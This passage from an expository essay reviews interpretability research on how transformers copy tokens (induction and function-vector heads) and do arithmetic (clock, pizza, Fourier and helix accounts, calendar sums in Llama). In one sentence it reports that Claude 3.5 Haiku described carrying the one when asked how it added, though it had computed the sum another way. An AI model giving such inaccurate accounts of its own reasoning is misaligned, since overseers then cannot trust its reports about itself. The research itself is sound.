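where *M* turns the vector for a token into a higher logit for that same token.

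For example, suppose that each token's vector has a 1 in its own entry and 0 everywhere else, and that *W* is five times the identity matrix. At the second "Priya", the score for "Nair" is 5 and the other three positions score 0, so the head gives "Nair" *e*<sup>5</sup>/(*e*<sup>5</sup> + 3), or 98%, of its attention. If *M* is four times the identity matrix, the logit of "Nair" rises by 3.9, which multiplies the ratio of its probability to that of a word that hasn't appeared by about 50.

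Elhage and colleagues tested their account on a random sequence of tokens repeated three times. The training text doesn't help predict which random token follows which, but the induction heads still attended to the right positions. So they follow a rule that works for any pair of tokens, rather than relying on memorised pairs.

Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, recovered the same two steps with a different method. They trained a two-layer model, with one head per layer, to find a marker in a random sequence and repeat the token after it. They then split the weights into simple pieces, using a method related to that of Bushnaq and colleagues. Five of the six weight matrices needed only one piece each. The sixth, which carries the identity of the copied token, needed 11 because it had to distinguish 128 possible tokens. The identification premise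 is very well supported for toy models like these.

### Why one layer isn't enough

A head in a one-layer model can compare the current token with each earlier token, but it can't tell what came before each of them. Elhage and colleagues found that such models rely on fixed associations instead. At "Priya", a head might attend to any earlier "Nair" and make "Nair" more likely as the next token, if the two names often occurred together in training. This doesn't help with a pair of names the model never saw in training.

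Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved a limit on what one layer can do. In their argument, Alice knows the token that follows each position in a text, and Bob knows which position the model has to look up. A layer of attention computes weighted averages, so Alice could condense her half of the text into a few sums per head, and Bob could finish the calculation from those. But Alice doesn't know which token Bob needs. Her message must have room for all of them, and so must the heads. For a text of *n* tokens, this gives

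$$h \times m \times p \ge \frac{n-1}{2C}$$

where *h* is the number of heads, *m* the length of the vectors, *p* the number of bits of precision and *C* a constant. The size of a one-layer model has to grow in proportion to the length of the text. With two layers, one head in each is enough, and only the precision has to grow, in proportion to the logarithm of the length.

The theorem alone doesn't explain why real one-layer models lack induction heads. A model with 12 heads and vectors of 768 numbers, at 16 bits each, has a size of about 147,000, well above the bound for a text of 8,000 tokens. Perhaps such a model could do the task with the right weights, but training doesn't find them.

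### From two layers to 13 billion parameters

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, looked for induction heads in larger models. They couldn't trace the weights there as they had in two-layer models, so they defined an induction head by what it does on repeated random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the earlier match and raise that token's logit.

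Induction heads are defined by their behaviour, so they can use different algorithms. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw signs of a second algorithm, in which the earlier head finds the first "Priya" and passes on its position, and the induction head then attends to the position after it. The models they studied most closely can't do this, because they don't store positions in the residual stream.

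Olsson and colleagues also made the much broader claim that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in large models. Many researchers use "in-context learning" to mean few-shot learning from examples in the prompt, such as completing "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:" with "Cairo". Olsson and colleagues instead measured it by how much lower a model's loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th.

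They studied 34 models and offered six lines of evidence. This is how they rated each as support for the claim that induction heads do most of the work:

| Evidence | Small models without MLPs | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads and in-context learning appear together | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational |
| A change of design shifts both | Medium, interventional | Medium, interventional | Weak, interventional |
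| Ablation | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | – |
| Examples of abstract matching | – | – | Plausibility |
| Analysis of how the heads work | Weak, mechanistic | – | – |
| Similarity of small and large models | – | – | Analogy |

The first line of evidence is a sudden change early in training. Within a short window, induction heads form and the difference in loss between the two positions grows from less than 0.15 to about 0.4. At 0.4, the right token is on average about 1.5 times as probable at the later position. The one-layer models had no such jump. The shared timing is unlikely to be a coincidence, but both changes could have a common cause. For instance, the models might be learning to combine heads in different layers, which would make many other mechanisms possible too. For the largest models, Olsson and colleagues also had only about 15 saved copies from all of training, so they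 couldn't time the changes precisely.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" tested for a causal link between the two by changing the models so that a head could mix each position's key with the key of the position before it. This gives a single layer the information that a previous-token head would otherwise supply. One-layer models then developed in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier in training than usual.

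Ablation gave the most direct evidence. In small models without MLPs, removing induction heads eliminated nearly all in-context learning. In small models with MLPs, the results were only suggestive, because interactions between heads and MLPs can also produce in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues ran no ablations on the full-scale series, which runs from 13 million to 13 billion parameters.

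For the largest model, "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" gives examples instead. One test used made-up lines such as "June lion: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", in which the number showed whether the line paired a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit. One head gave about 65% of its attention to earlier lines of the right kind, although the words differed. The same head also copied random tokens, and another head translated between English, French and German. These examples show that induction heads can do more than literal copying, but a few chosen heads can't show how much of a model's in-context learning depends on them.

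"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" found that the difference in loss settled at about 0.4 in every model with more than one layer, whether it had two layers or 13 billion parameters. This should have raised doubts about the measure. A 13-billion-parameter model is surely far better than a two-layer model at picking up tasks from examples, so the difference in loss doesn't measure that ability.

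### Function-vector heads

*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which other researchers had described in 2023 and 2024. The output of a function-vector head represents the task that the examples in the prompt demonstrate, such as giving the opposite of a word.

To find these heads, Yin and Steinhardt averaged each head's output over many prompts for the same task. They then shuffled the answers in a prompt, so that "hot" might go with "small" and "big" with "cold", and replaced the head's output with its average from proper prompts. The head's score is

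$$P(\text{right answer} \mid \text{shuffled prompt, average output inserted}) - P(\text{right answer} \mid \text{shuffled prompt})$$

If inserting the output raises the probability of "slow" as the opposite of "fast" from 5% to 30%, the head scores 0.25 on that prompt.

One study scored every attention head in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters for induction and function-vector behavior. It then ablated between 1% and 20% of the heads and tested the models on 19 few-shot tasks. Ablating function-vector heads reduced performance more than ablating induction heads, and the difference was greater in larger models.

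The first test suggested that induction heads still mattered. Because heads that score highly as induction heads also tend to score fairly highly as function-vector heads, and vice versa, Yin and Steinhardt repeated the test, sparing the top 2% of function-vector heads when they ablated induction heads. In models above a billion parameters, ablating induction heads then did about as little damage as ablating random heads. Ablating function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still did serious damage. Yin and Steinhardt think the overlap between the two types misled earlier studies that ablated induction heads and saw few-shot accuracy fall, including one by Bansal and colleagues (2023) on a 66-billion-parameter model.

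The pattern was reversed on the loss measure that Olsson and colleagues used. In models above 345 million parameters, ablating induction heads reduced that measure more than ablating function-vector heads did, though the gap shrank as models grew. So much of the apparent contradiction between the two studies comes from using one term for two abilities.

The comparison somewhat favours function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt chose them for their effect on few-shot answers, and chose induction heads for where they attend in random text. The function-vector heads were therefore likely to matter more for few-shot accuracy, even though most of the test tasks were different from the ones used for selection. The trend with size is also less certain for the smallest models, because 2% of the 48 heads in the 70-million-parameter model, where the two types mattered about equally, is a single head.

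### Training a model not to copy

In the Pythia models, induction heads appear well before function-vector heads, and many function-vector heads began as induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt never saw a function-vector head become an induction head. They suggest that induction might be a step toward the function-vector mechanism, which would make induction heads important during training even if they matter little afterwards.

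Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested this by training a 1-billion-parameter model with little incentive to copy. Whenever a pair of neighbouring tokens had already occurred in the same context, they left the second token out of the loss, which excluded 31.7% of the training tokens. On repeated random sequences, the model's accuracy was 13.3% after 5,000 steps, compared with 93.7% for an ordinary model. A model trained with an equal number of randomly chosen tokens excluded scored 93.5%, so the drop came from which tokens they excluded, not how many.

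They then gave the fully trained models 34 few-shot tasks that call for new answers, such as naming a capital. The model with little incentive to copy averaged 19.5% and the ordinary model 20.6%. In some tasks, though, the right answer often appears among the examples by chance, so a model can get it right by copying. Without the prompts where this happened, the ordinary model fell to 15.1%, while the model with little incentive to copy scored 22.1%. Copying apparently hurt performance when the right answer wasn't among the examples.

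This is good evidence that models can learn few-shot tasks without the usual sudden rise of induction heads. The altered model still developed some induction heads, though fewer and weaker than usual, so the result doesn't show that they are unnecessary. The main comparison also rests on one training run of each kind, although a comparison at 2.8 billion parameters showed similar trends.

The loss measure, by contrast, got worse over training in the model with little incentive to copy, even as that model learned the few-shot tasks. By a rough calculation, copying alone could produce the usual value. If copying lowers the loss by 1.25 on 32% of the tokens late in a text, and context doesn't help with anything else, the average improvement is 0.32 × 1.25 = 0.4.

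### Copying tokens and copying meanings

When a model translates a word from earlier in the prompt, it copies the word's meaning rather than its tokens. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found that different heads handle these two kinds of copying. Token induction heads, the familiar type, copy individual tokens, while concept induction heads attend to the last token of a word and copy the meaning of the whole word. For example, when a model is about to copy "windowpane" as several tokens, a token head attends to "window" and a concept head attends to the word's last token.

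Feucht and colleagues separately ablated token heads and concept heads in four models with roughly 7 to 8 billion parameters. Without its top token heads, Llama 2 7B could no longer copy nonsense, but it could still translate words and copy ordinary English. When asked to repeat a sentence that began "I have reread, not without pleasure, my comments", it produced a paraphrase that didn't mention pleasure. Llama 3 8B, also with token heads ablated, rewrote a Python loop as an equivalent single line. Ablating concept heads made the models worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms, but they could still copy word for word. The results for token heads were less clear in Pythia-6.9B.

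The name "dual-route" comes from a theory that people can read either by sounding out letters or by recognising whole words. Some patients who can no longer sound out words because of brain damage read "canary" as "parrot".

Concept heads and function-vector heads are related but do different things. Feucht and colleagues took the outputs of concept heads in Llama 2 7B from a prompt for translating "child" from Spanish to Italian and inserted them into a prompt for translating another word from Japanese to Chinese. The model then wrote the Chinese word for "child". Inserting the outputs of function-vector heads from another prompt changed the language of the answer but kept its meaning.

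This result supports Olsson and colleagues' expectation that larger models would match and copy meanings as well as tokens. But the strongest token heads and the strongest concept heads in these models are mostly different, whereas Olsson and colleagues had pictured the same heads doing both. A researcher who searched a large model only for heads that copy random tokens would miss most of the heads that copy meanings.

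### Newer ablations

Some recent studies still give induction heads a central role. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that ablating more than three of the top induction heads in Llama 3.1 8B effectively stopped the model from detecting patterns such as repetition in a few-shot test. However, such tasks are close to what induction heads already do, and the study ranked heads by where they attend, so some of them may also have been function-vector heads. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes induction heads that predict artificial sequences more accurately as the model processes more of them. These heads depended on others that compare the wider context, and ablating those others made the induction heads less accurate.

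*Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found strong induction heads in all eight of the small open models it tested. The best head in each gave between 87% and 98% of its attention to the right token, compared with about 1% for a random head. But ablating the MLP in the same layer damaged copying at least as much as ablating the head. The highest score was in Pythia-160M, where Venkatesh had found no working induction heads.

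The most informative newer experiment changes how a model is built while keeping its training text the same. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) compared an ordinary 36-layer model with 3 billion parameters to two alternatives. One starts with four layers and grows during training by repeatedly duplicating blocks of layers, and the other passes text through the same block of eight layers twice. In all three models, function-vector heads mattered more for few-shot tasks and induction heads for the improvement in loss, as Yin and Steinhardt had found. But the grown and looped models relied more on induction heads for both than the ordinary model did. The importance of a head therefore depends on how the model is built as well as on the model's size.

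Unlike most language models, the grown model also inherited mechanisms from an earlier one. Ten of its 12 strongest induction heads descend from two heads in the four-layer model it started as. For a system built this way, a small model would be good evidence about the large one because of this inheritance, much as rats are good evidence about people because the two species share ancestors.

### Why copying is a favourable case

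Induction heads do appear in larger models. Researchers have found heads that match and copy in models ranging from two-layer ones to one with 13 billion parameters, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the mechanism in larger models as more complex but the core principle as the same. Olsson and colleagues suggested how much in-context learning these heads account for, but that share doesn't transfer unchanged. Induction heads account for nearly all of the improvement in loss in the smallest attention-only models and still contribute to it in larger ones, but ordinary models above a billion parameters can do few-shot tasks almost as well without them if their function-vector heads are intact. Of the four premises, the one about size is therefore fairly safe for induction heads, but the one about role isn't. None of these experiments ablated heads in a frontier system, so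 induction heads could play yet another role there.

Induction heads probably transfer so well because copying helps with almost any text. Names recur in novels, phrases in legal documents, and "public static void" in Java code. The 31.7% of tokens that Şahin and colleagues removed gives a rough idea of how often copying can help. Trott makes the related point that induction heads work on sequences of tokens, which are what a model has to predict, rather than on categories that linguists introduced. Training therefore strongly favors copying in models of any size, and two layers are enough to do it.

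Induction heads also seem fairly robust to the choice of training text. When Olsson and colleagues retrained their small models on only books, the same sudden change occurred. A simplified corpus should work too if characters and objects recur within each story, because induction heads rely on repetition within a text. If a phrase such as "once upon a time" appears once in each of a million stories, a model can memorise it, and an induction head doesn't help predict it.

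Few skills are useful as often as copying. A model can copy something on nearly every page of text, whereas addition helps only with the occasional sum, and children's stories contain hardly any sums.

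## Addition, from toy models to large ones

Researchers who study arithmetic have mostly used toy models trained only on a table of sums. The data contains no sentences, so researchers can't use these models to study how simplified language affects a model. They can still use them to test the inference from small models to large ones, as an extreme case of the trade-off between how fully a mechanism can be identified and how broad the training text is. Researchers can check the mechanism on every possible input, but hardly any training data could be narrower.

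### Addition as rotation

The standard toy task is modular addition, in which numbers start again after a fixed limit, like the hours on a clock. Three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. Each number was a separate token, so nothing in the input showed that 8 comes after 7. The network soon memorised its training pairs but needed about 10,000 passes through them before it could add the others.

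Nanda and colleagues then worked out from the weights how the network adds. It places each number on a circle and turns addition into rotation:

1. The network represents the number *a* by cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), the coordinates of a point at the angle *wa*. Here *w* = 2π*k*/113 for some whole number *k*.
2. The attention heads and the MLP combine the points for *a* and *b* into the point for their sum, using two identities from school trigonometry:

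$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

3. The output weights give each candidate answer *c* the score cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)). This reaches its maximum of 1 only when *c* is the right answer.

A modulus of 5 is small enough to work through by hand. With *k* = 1, each step around the circle is 72°, so 3 is at 216° and 4 is at 288°. The first identity gives (−0.81)(0.31) − (−0.59)(−0.95) = −0.81, and the second gives (−0.59)(0.31) + (−0.81)(−0.95) = 0.59. These are the coordinates of the point at 144°, which is where 2 is. The candidates then score as follows:

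| Candidate | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |

The answer is 2, which is right, because 3 + 4 = 7 and 7 − 5 = 2.

With 113 numbers on one circle, the right answer would score 1 and its neighbours 0.998, which leaves almost no margin for error. The network therefore uses five circles at once, with *k* = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Neighbouring numbers are 45° apart on the first circle and 166° apart on the last. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 in total and its neighbours about −2.

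The evidence for this account is unusually strong. Five cosine terms of the predicted form explain 95% of the variation in the network's logits. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits greatly increased the loss, while keeping only those five reduced it by 70%.

### Clocks and pizzas

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks to add modulo 59 and argued that not all of them use this algorithm, which they called the clock. The clock has to multiply the coordinates of one number by those of the other, which attention can do. When the researchers fixed the attention to weight both numbers equally, the network could only average their vectors before the MLP. It still learned to add, using what they called the pizza algorithm.

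The pizza algorithm uses the point halfway between the two numbers. On a clock face, the point halfway between 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2 o'clock, and so does the point halfway between 12 and 4. The point halfway between 10 and 6 lies on the same line through the centre, on the opposite side. All three pairs add up to 4 modulo 12. Each possible sum has its own line, so the network only has to identify the line closest to the point. The regions around the lines are like slices of a pizza.

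The method fails when the two numbers are opposite each other. The point halfway between 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the point halfway between 2 and 8, although the sums differ. The scores reflect this weakness:

$$\text{clock: } \cos(w(a+b-c)) \qquad \text{pizza: } \left|\cos\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right| \cos(w(a+b-c))$$

On the clock face, the extra factor is 0.97 for 1 and 2, 0.26 for 1 and 6, and 0 for 1 and 7. A network can compensate by using several circles, because numbers that are opposite on one circle needn't be opposite on another. Zhong and colleagues' pizza network was 33% accurate when restricted to one circle and 91% accurate with three. The pizza formula explained over 99% of the variation in the network's output for a given circle, compared with about 75% for the clock formula.

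If this is right, the two networks behave the same way and have similar representations but use different algorithms. A researcher who only checked whether numbers lay on circles couldn't tell them apart.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, reply that both networks implement the same algorithm. They plotted the joint activity of all the first-layer neurons that use the same circle, rather than examining neurons one at a time, for every pair of numbers. A clock should place every pair on the edge of a circle, whereas a pizza, which adds two points on a circle, should fill in a disc. They found a disc in both of the networks they tested from the original study, including the supposed clock. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, neurons in both designs also tended to respond most strongly when the two numbers were equal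 or close together, which Zhong and colleagues had treated as the distinguishing feature of a pizza. They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

This is good evidence that the networks are more alike than they first seemed. Whether they share one algorithm depends on how much detail the description includes. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also studied a design that keeps the two numbers separate and produces a torus, the surface of a doughnut, instead of a disc. They count it as the same kind of solution because flattening a torus in the right way gives the disc. The two attention designs also differed by a small but statistically reliable amount. The original study measured how little a network's confidence depends on the distance between the inputs, and its example pizza scored 0.17 while its example clock scored 0.85.

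This claim took two years to dispute, even though the networks have one layer and only 3,481 possible inputs, and researchers had full access to all of them. That is discouraging for anyone hoping to compare algorithms across large models.

### One family, different members

Chughtai and colleagues tested whether different networks learn the same solution to a more general task. They used seven mathematical groups. A group is a set of operations that can be done one after another, such as the 120 ways to rearrange five objects. Given two rearrangements, the network had to output the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing both.

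They found one algorithm that covers all seven groups. The network represents each operation as a matrix, multiplies the two matrices, and compares the product with the matrix of every candidate answer. Nanda and colleagues' algorithm is a special case in which the matrices are rotations of a circle.

Every group allows several suitable sets of matrices. In 50 training runs on the rearrangement task, most networks used two sets and some used more. Which sets they used also varied, and these weren't always the simpler ones. Transformers used fewer sets than plain MLPs did, although the transformers had more parameters.

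Modular addition shows why the choice can be arbitrary. Because 113 is prime, multiplying every number from 0 to 112 by 14 only reorders them, which turns the circle with *k* = 1 into the one with *k* = 14. Nothing in the task favours one circle over another. The number of circles also varies. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) summarises earlier work that found three to eight circles in one-layer transformers and about half as many circles as the modulus in one-layer MLPs.

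If a large model adds in the same general way as these toy models, its representations of numbers should lie on circles, but we can't use the toy models to predict which circles.

### Last digits and rough sizes

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, found circles in a language model doing ordinary addition, which has no obvious need for them because it doesn't wrap around. They trained GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, further on prompts such as "Put together 15 and 93. Answer:", with numbers up to 260. The model then got 99.7% of new sums right.

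Zhou and colleagues measured how strongly each layer's output favoured each number from 0 to 520 as the answer, then used Fourier analysis to write the results as a sum of waves. Long waves favoured all the numbers near 108, the right answer. Short waves, with periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, favoured numbers that had the right remainder when divided by the period. A wave with period 2, for example, favoured every even number. A wave repeats after each period as a circle does after each turn, so this is the toy models' representation with different periods.

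The model apparently uses the long waves to estimate the size of the sum and, separately, the short waves to work out the last digit. When the researchers removed the long waves from the MLPs, accuracy fell to 36%, and the wrong answers were off by 10, 50 or 100 but still had the right last digit. When they removed the short waves from the attention layers, accuracy fell to 78%, and the wrong answers were off by less than 6.

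Zhou and colleagues also trained the same architecture from scratch on addition alone. It reached 94.4% accuracy, showed no sign of the short waves, and was often off by one. GPT-2 small, with 124 million parameters, reached only 54% in the same test. When they gave GPT-2 small the number vectors from a pretrained model, froze them, and trained everything else from scratch, it reached 100% in all five runs.

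This is one of the cleanest tests of the text premise, because the models were the same size and differed only in their earlier training. A researcher who studied addition only in the network trained on sums alone would have found how it roughly estimates the answer, but missed how the last digit is computed. A different training setup might have produced the short waves, since the modular networks learned their circles starting from random weights. But their task wraps around, unlike ordinary addition.

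Zhou and colleagues couldn't examine the insides of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2, so they looked at the models' mistakes. Every wrong answer from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 was off by a multiple of 10, as were 87% of those from PaLM 2. This is consistent with a separate mechanism for the last digit, but it is weak evidence, because a child who forgets to carry the one is also off by exactly 10.

### A helix, or a bag of heuristics?

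In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied GPT-J (6 billion parameters), Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B without training them further. They proposed that each model represents a number from 0 to 99 by its position on a line and on four circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, so they called the whole shape a generalised helix. On this account, 17 and 27 have the same position on the first three circles but different positions on the fourth and on the line.

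To test this, they fitted the helix to the model's vectors and patched the fitted version into a run with a different first number. In GPT-J, patching in the real vector raised the logit of the right sum by 8.34, and patching in the helix, which needs only nine numbers, raised it by 7.21. A version built from the vectors' nine main directions of variation, with no assumption about their shape, raised it by 6.13. The helix did worse than that version on some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5, so it probably doesn't capture everything the model represents about a number.

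Kantamneni and Tegmark then traced the steps in GPT-J. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the helices for both numbers to the last position. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later MLPs convert it into an answer. They conclude that all three models use the clock algorithm.

That conclusion goes further than their evidence. They show that the inputs and the result have the same circular form, but they concede that they couldn't isolate how the MLPs compute the result from the inputs. The clock and pizza algorithms differ in exactly this step, and a table of memorised sums could also perform it.

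Nikankin and colleagues, in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), had already given a rival account of the same three models. They argue that the models add by using a collection of heuristics, each carried out by a few neurons, rather than a single algorithm. One neuron might respond when a number falls within a certain range and make a matching range of answers more likely. The models can determine the answer only by combining several heuristics.

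The two accounts may be more similar than they sound. A neuron that responds whenever the sum ends in 4 can be described as a heuristic or as part of a circle with period 10. The more important question is whether the neurons cover all sums systematically, as the circles would require, or implement separate rules learned from common cases.

Anthropic's researchers found a similar division of labour in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024. According to *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), the model completes "36+59=" by two routes at once. One estimates the rough size of the sum, and the other retrieves the fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Combining the two results gives 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, its reply instead described carrying the one, the method taught in schools. The last-digit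 features were also active in text with no explicit sum, such as a list of references in which a journal's year follows from its volume number.

Models from three developers compute a sum's rough size and its last digit separately, and this agreement is better evidence of transfer than any one of these studies. The link to the toy models is weaker. Both toy and large models represent numbers on circles, but looking up final digits is not obviously the same as either the clock or the pizza algorithm.

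### Six months after August

Unlike ordinary sums, questions about the calendar match the toy task. For example, "What month is six months after August?" requires addition modulo 12. Earlier work had also shown that language models arrange the months in a circle, so anyone who knew the toy models would expect a large model to answer by rotating around that circle. It would start at 240° for August, the eighth month, and add 180° for the six months. The total, 420°, is equivalent to 60°, which is February.

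In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tested this in Llama 3.1 8B. They found that the model instead adds 8 and 6 to get 14, using the same machinery as for ordinary sums, and then converts 14 to February.

They asked about every month with every interval from one to 24 months, and put similar questions about weekdays and hours. The mistakes alone are a strong hint. For a model that rotates around a circle, passing December should be no harder than passing June. Llama's accuracy instead depended on how many times the sum went past the end of the cycle:

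| Sum before conversion | Months | Weekdays | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within the first cycle | 100% | 95% | 100% |
| In the second cycle | 68% | 88% | 81% |
| In the third cycle | 31% | 25% | 18% |

(Longer intervals are also more common in the lower rows, so some of the decline could have that cause.)

To find where the addition happens, the researchers looked for a small set of directions in the residual stream that carries one piece of information, such as the starting month. Patching the right directions from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should make the model answer December, which is two months after October. This worked 93% of the time at the last position in the prompt, just before the MLP in layer 18. Just after that MLP, the success rate was about 80 percentage points lower, but the researchers could now patch the answer as a whole. The MLP in layer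 18 therefore seems to combine the month with the interval. The same layer does this for weekdays, hours and ordinary sums.

Feucht and colleagues found the circle of months throughout the model at the word "August". At the last position, where the addition takes place, the circle didn't appear reliably until layers 22 to 25, after the addition had happened.

In their most convincing tests, they patched results from one task into another. When they inserted the result of "6+8=" into a question about months, Llama answered "February", and such patches worked about as often as Llama answers these questions correctly on its own. They also inserted the result of "six months after August" into an unrelated sum. Llama usually answered 14, or sometimes 114, and the patch never made it more likely to name a month. The researchers suggest that the extra hundred appears because calendar questions never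 involve sums that large, so the model doesn't need to represent the hundreds digit.

This second test can separate the two algorithms. March is the right answer when the sum is 3 and also when it is 15. A model that added modulo 12 would represent both sums as the same point on a circle, but in Llama the patches produced different numbers for the two cases. In 63% of the months questions that Llama got wrong, such as "twenty months after October", the patch still revealed the correct sum, here 30. The model made these errors because it added correctly but then failed to work out which month the sum stands for.

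### Inside the addition

Llama adds on circles, though not on the circle of months. Feucht and colleagues trained simple classifiers on ordinary sums to find the circles with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, then used them on the calendar questions. By moving the model's position on these circles, they could change the sum it was working with. For "four months after March", moving the sum from 7 to 6 should change the answer from July to June. Across all the questions, the answers mostly changed as intended.

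However, this worked only when the researchers enlarged the circles to ten times their natural size. Several of them work at the interpretability company Goodfire, whose account of the study, *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, calls the story "compelling, but incomplete" for this reason. Other directions probably also represent part of the sum.

Only 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in layer 18, do most of that layer's work. Switching them off lowered accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%. Switching off every other neuron in the layer's MLP lowered it only to 86%. The neurons fall into groups, one for each period, and each group solves a small modular sum. For 6 + 8, these are:

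$$0 + 0 = 0 \ (\text{mod } 2), \qquad 1 + 3 = 4 \ (\text{mod } 5), \qquad 6 + 8 = 4 \ (\text{mod } 10)$$

These remainders fit 4, 14, 24 and so on, and the larger circles pick out 14. A circle with period 100 has a separate place for every number up to 100, but neighbouring numbers are very close together on it, and the small circles help to separate them. Switching off just the two neurons for odd and even shifted the model's probability to the months on either side of the right one.

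Predictions based on a toy model would thus have been right about a surprising amount, including numbers on circles, neurons that each specialise in one period, and several small modular sums that together identify the answer. The error would have been to expect the modulus of the task. A network trained on a single table has nothing to reuse, so it builds circles for that table. Llama learned to add from text full of ordinary numbers, and it could use that skill for the calendar as well. Goodfire suggests that training encourages such reuse because a model has a limited number of parameters, which is plausible but untested. Reuse also fits the finding that Llama is poor at explicit questions such as "What is (a + b) mod 12?", which suggests that it had no general skill in modular addition to draw on.

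So the text premise is the main one that fails here. The toy networks built the circles they did because they were trained on a single table, and more training runs on the same table would not have revealed that.

The weekday results are less tidy. Patching from weekday questions into sums gave numbers that were consistently four too high, as if Monday were 5 instead of 1. Feucht and colleagues adjusted for this offset after seeing it, and they found that a different numbering was more consistent when they moved the model around its circles. They say they don't understand how Llama numbers the days, though switching off the 28 neurons does affect its answers. They also haven't worked out how the model converts 14 to February, and they didn't study subtraction or any other model.

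The conversion matters most for larger models. Llama 3.1 8B fails on 45% of the months questions that go past December. A model that answers them reliably must at least convert the sum to a month better, and it may not compute a sum like 14 at all.

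## What only larger models learn

A network trained only on sums lacked a mechanism for last digits because its training text was too narrow. A model can also lack a mechanism because it is too small, so researchers can't use small models to study mechanisms that form only in larger ones.

### Which tasks get the space

Small models often fail at tasks that they have enough parameters to perform. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) attribute this to competition between tasks. A language model learns many tasks at once, and when its capacity is limited, training uses that capacity for the tasks that lower the average loss most.

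They proved a version of this for a simple linear network that learns a mixture of tasks. Each task occurs with a frequency *p* and depends on several features, and each feature has a strength *s*, which measures how much it contributes to the answer. The network has to pass its input through a layer with room for only *N* features, where *N* is its width. The best it can do is rank all the features by their utility,

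$$u = p \times s$$

and keep the top *N*, whichever tasks they belong to.

Suppose that a common task makes up 92% of the examples and a rare task 8%, and that both have features with strengths 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. The utilities are then:

| | First feature | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common task | 0.92 | 0.23 | 0.102 | 0.058 |
| Rare task | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.009 | 0.005 |

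The rare task's first feature ranks fourth, behind three features of the common task. A network of width 3 therefore learns nothing about the rare task. A network of width 4 learns the first feature, but learning the second requires width 8. A network of width 3 could still learn three features of the rare task if it were trained on that task alone.

Huang and colleagues trained networks of many widths on mixtures of 32 tasks, and the results closely matched the ranking. When they extended some runs from 100,000 steps to a million, performance did not improve on the tasks the networks had failed to learn.

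Suppose simplifying the text leaves the common task with only its first two features. The rare task's first feature then moves up to third place, and a network of width 3 learns it. Huang and colleagues didn't study simplified text, so this is an extrapolation from their theorem, but it would explain why the smallest LittleLearner model beat its unfiltered counterpart on elementary mathematics. Simplification could just as easily have the opposite effect by making the rare task rarer. If the rare task's frequency in the original mixture fell from 8% to 4%, its first feature would drop to fifth place.

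*Emergent Abilities in Reduced-Scale Generative Language Models* (2024) provides some direct evidence that simpler text lets small models do more. Muckatira, Deshpande and colleagues filtered a general corpus down to passages made almost entirely of words found in transcripts of speech to children. They trained a 165-million-parameter model on these passages and gave it eight tests filtered in the same way. It averaged 64%, against 62% for Pythia-1B, which is six times larger.

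That lead depends on one test of whether one sentence follows from another, on which the small model scored 79% and Pythia-1B 50%. All the models' scores on the filtered version of this test are multiples of 1/14, which suggests that very few questions remained after filtering. Without this test, Pythia-1B is slightly ahead, at 63% to 62%. Matching a much larger model is still impressive, but the small model does so only on tests restricted to simple words. On the full versions, it averaged 56% and Pythia-1B 61%.

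### Learning a rare task and losing it again

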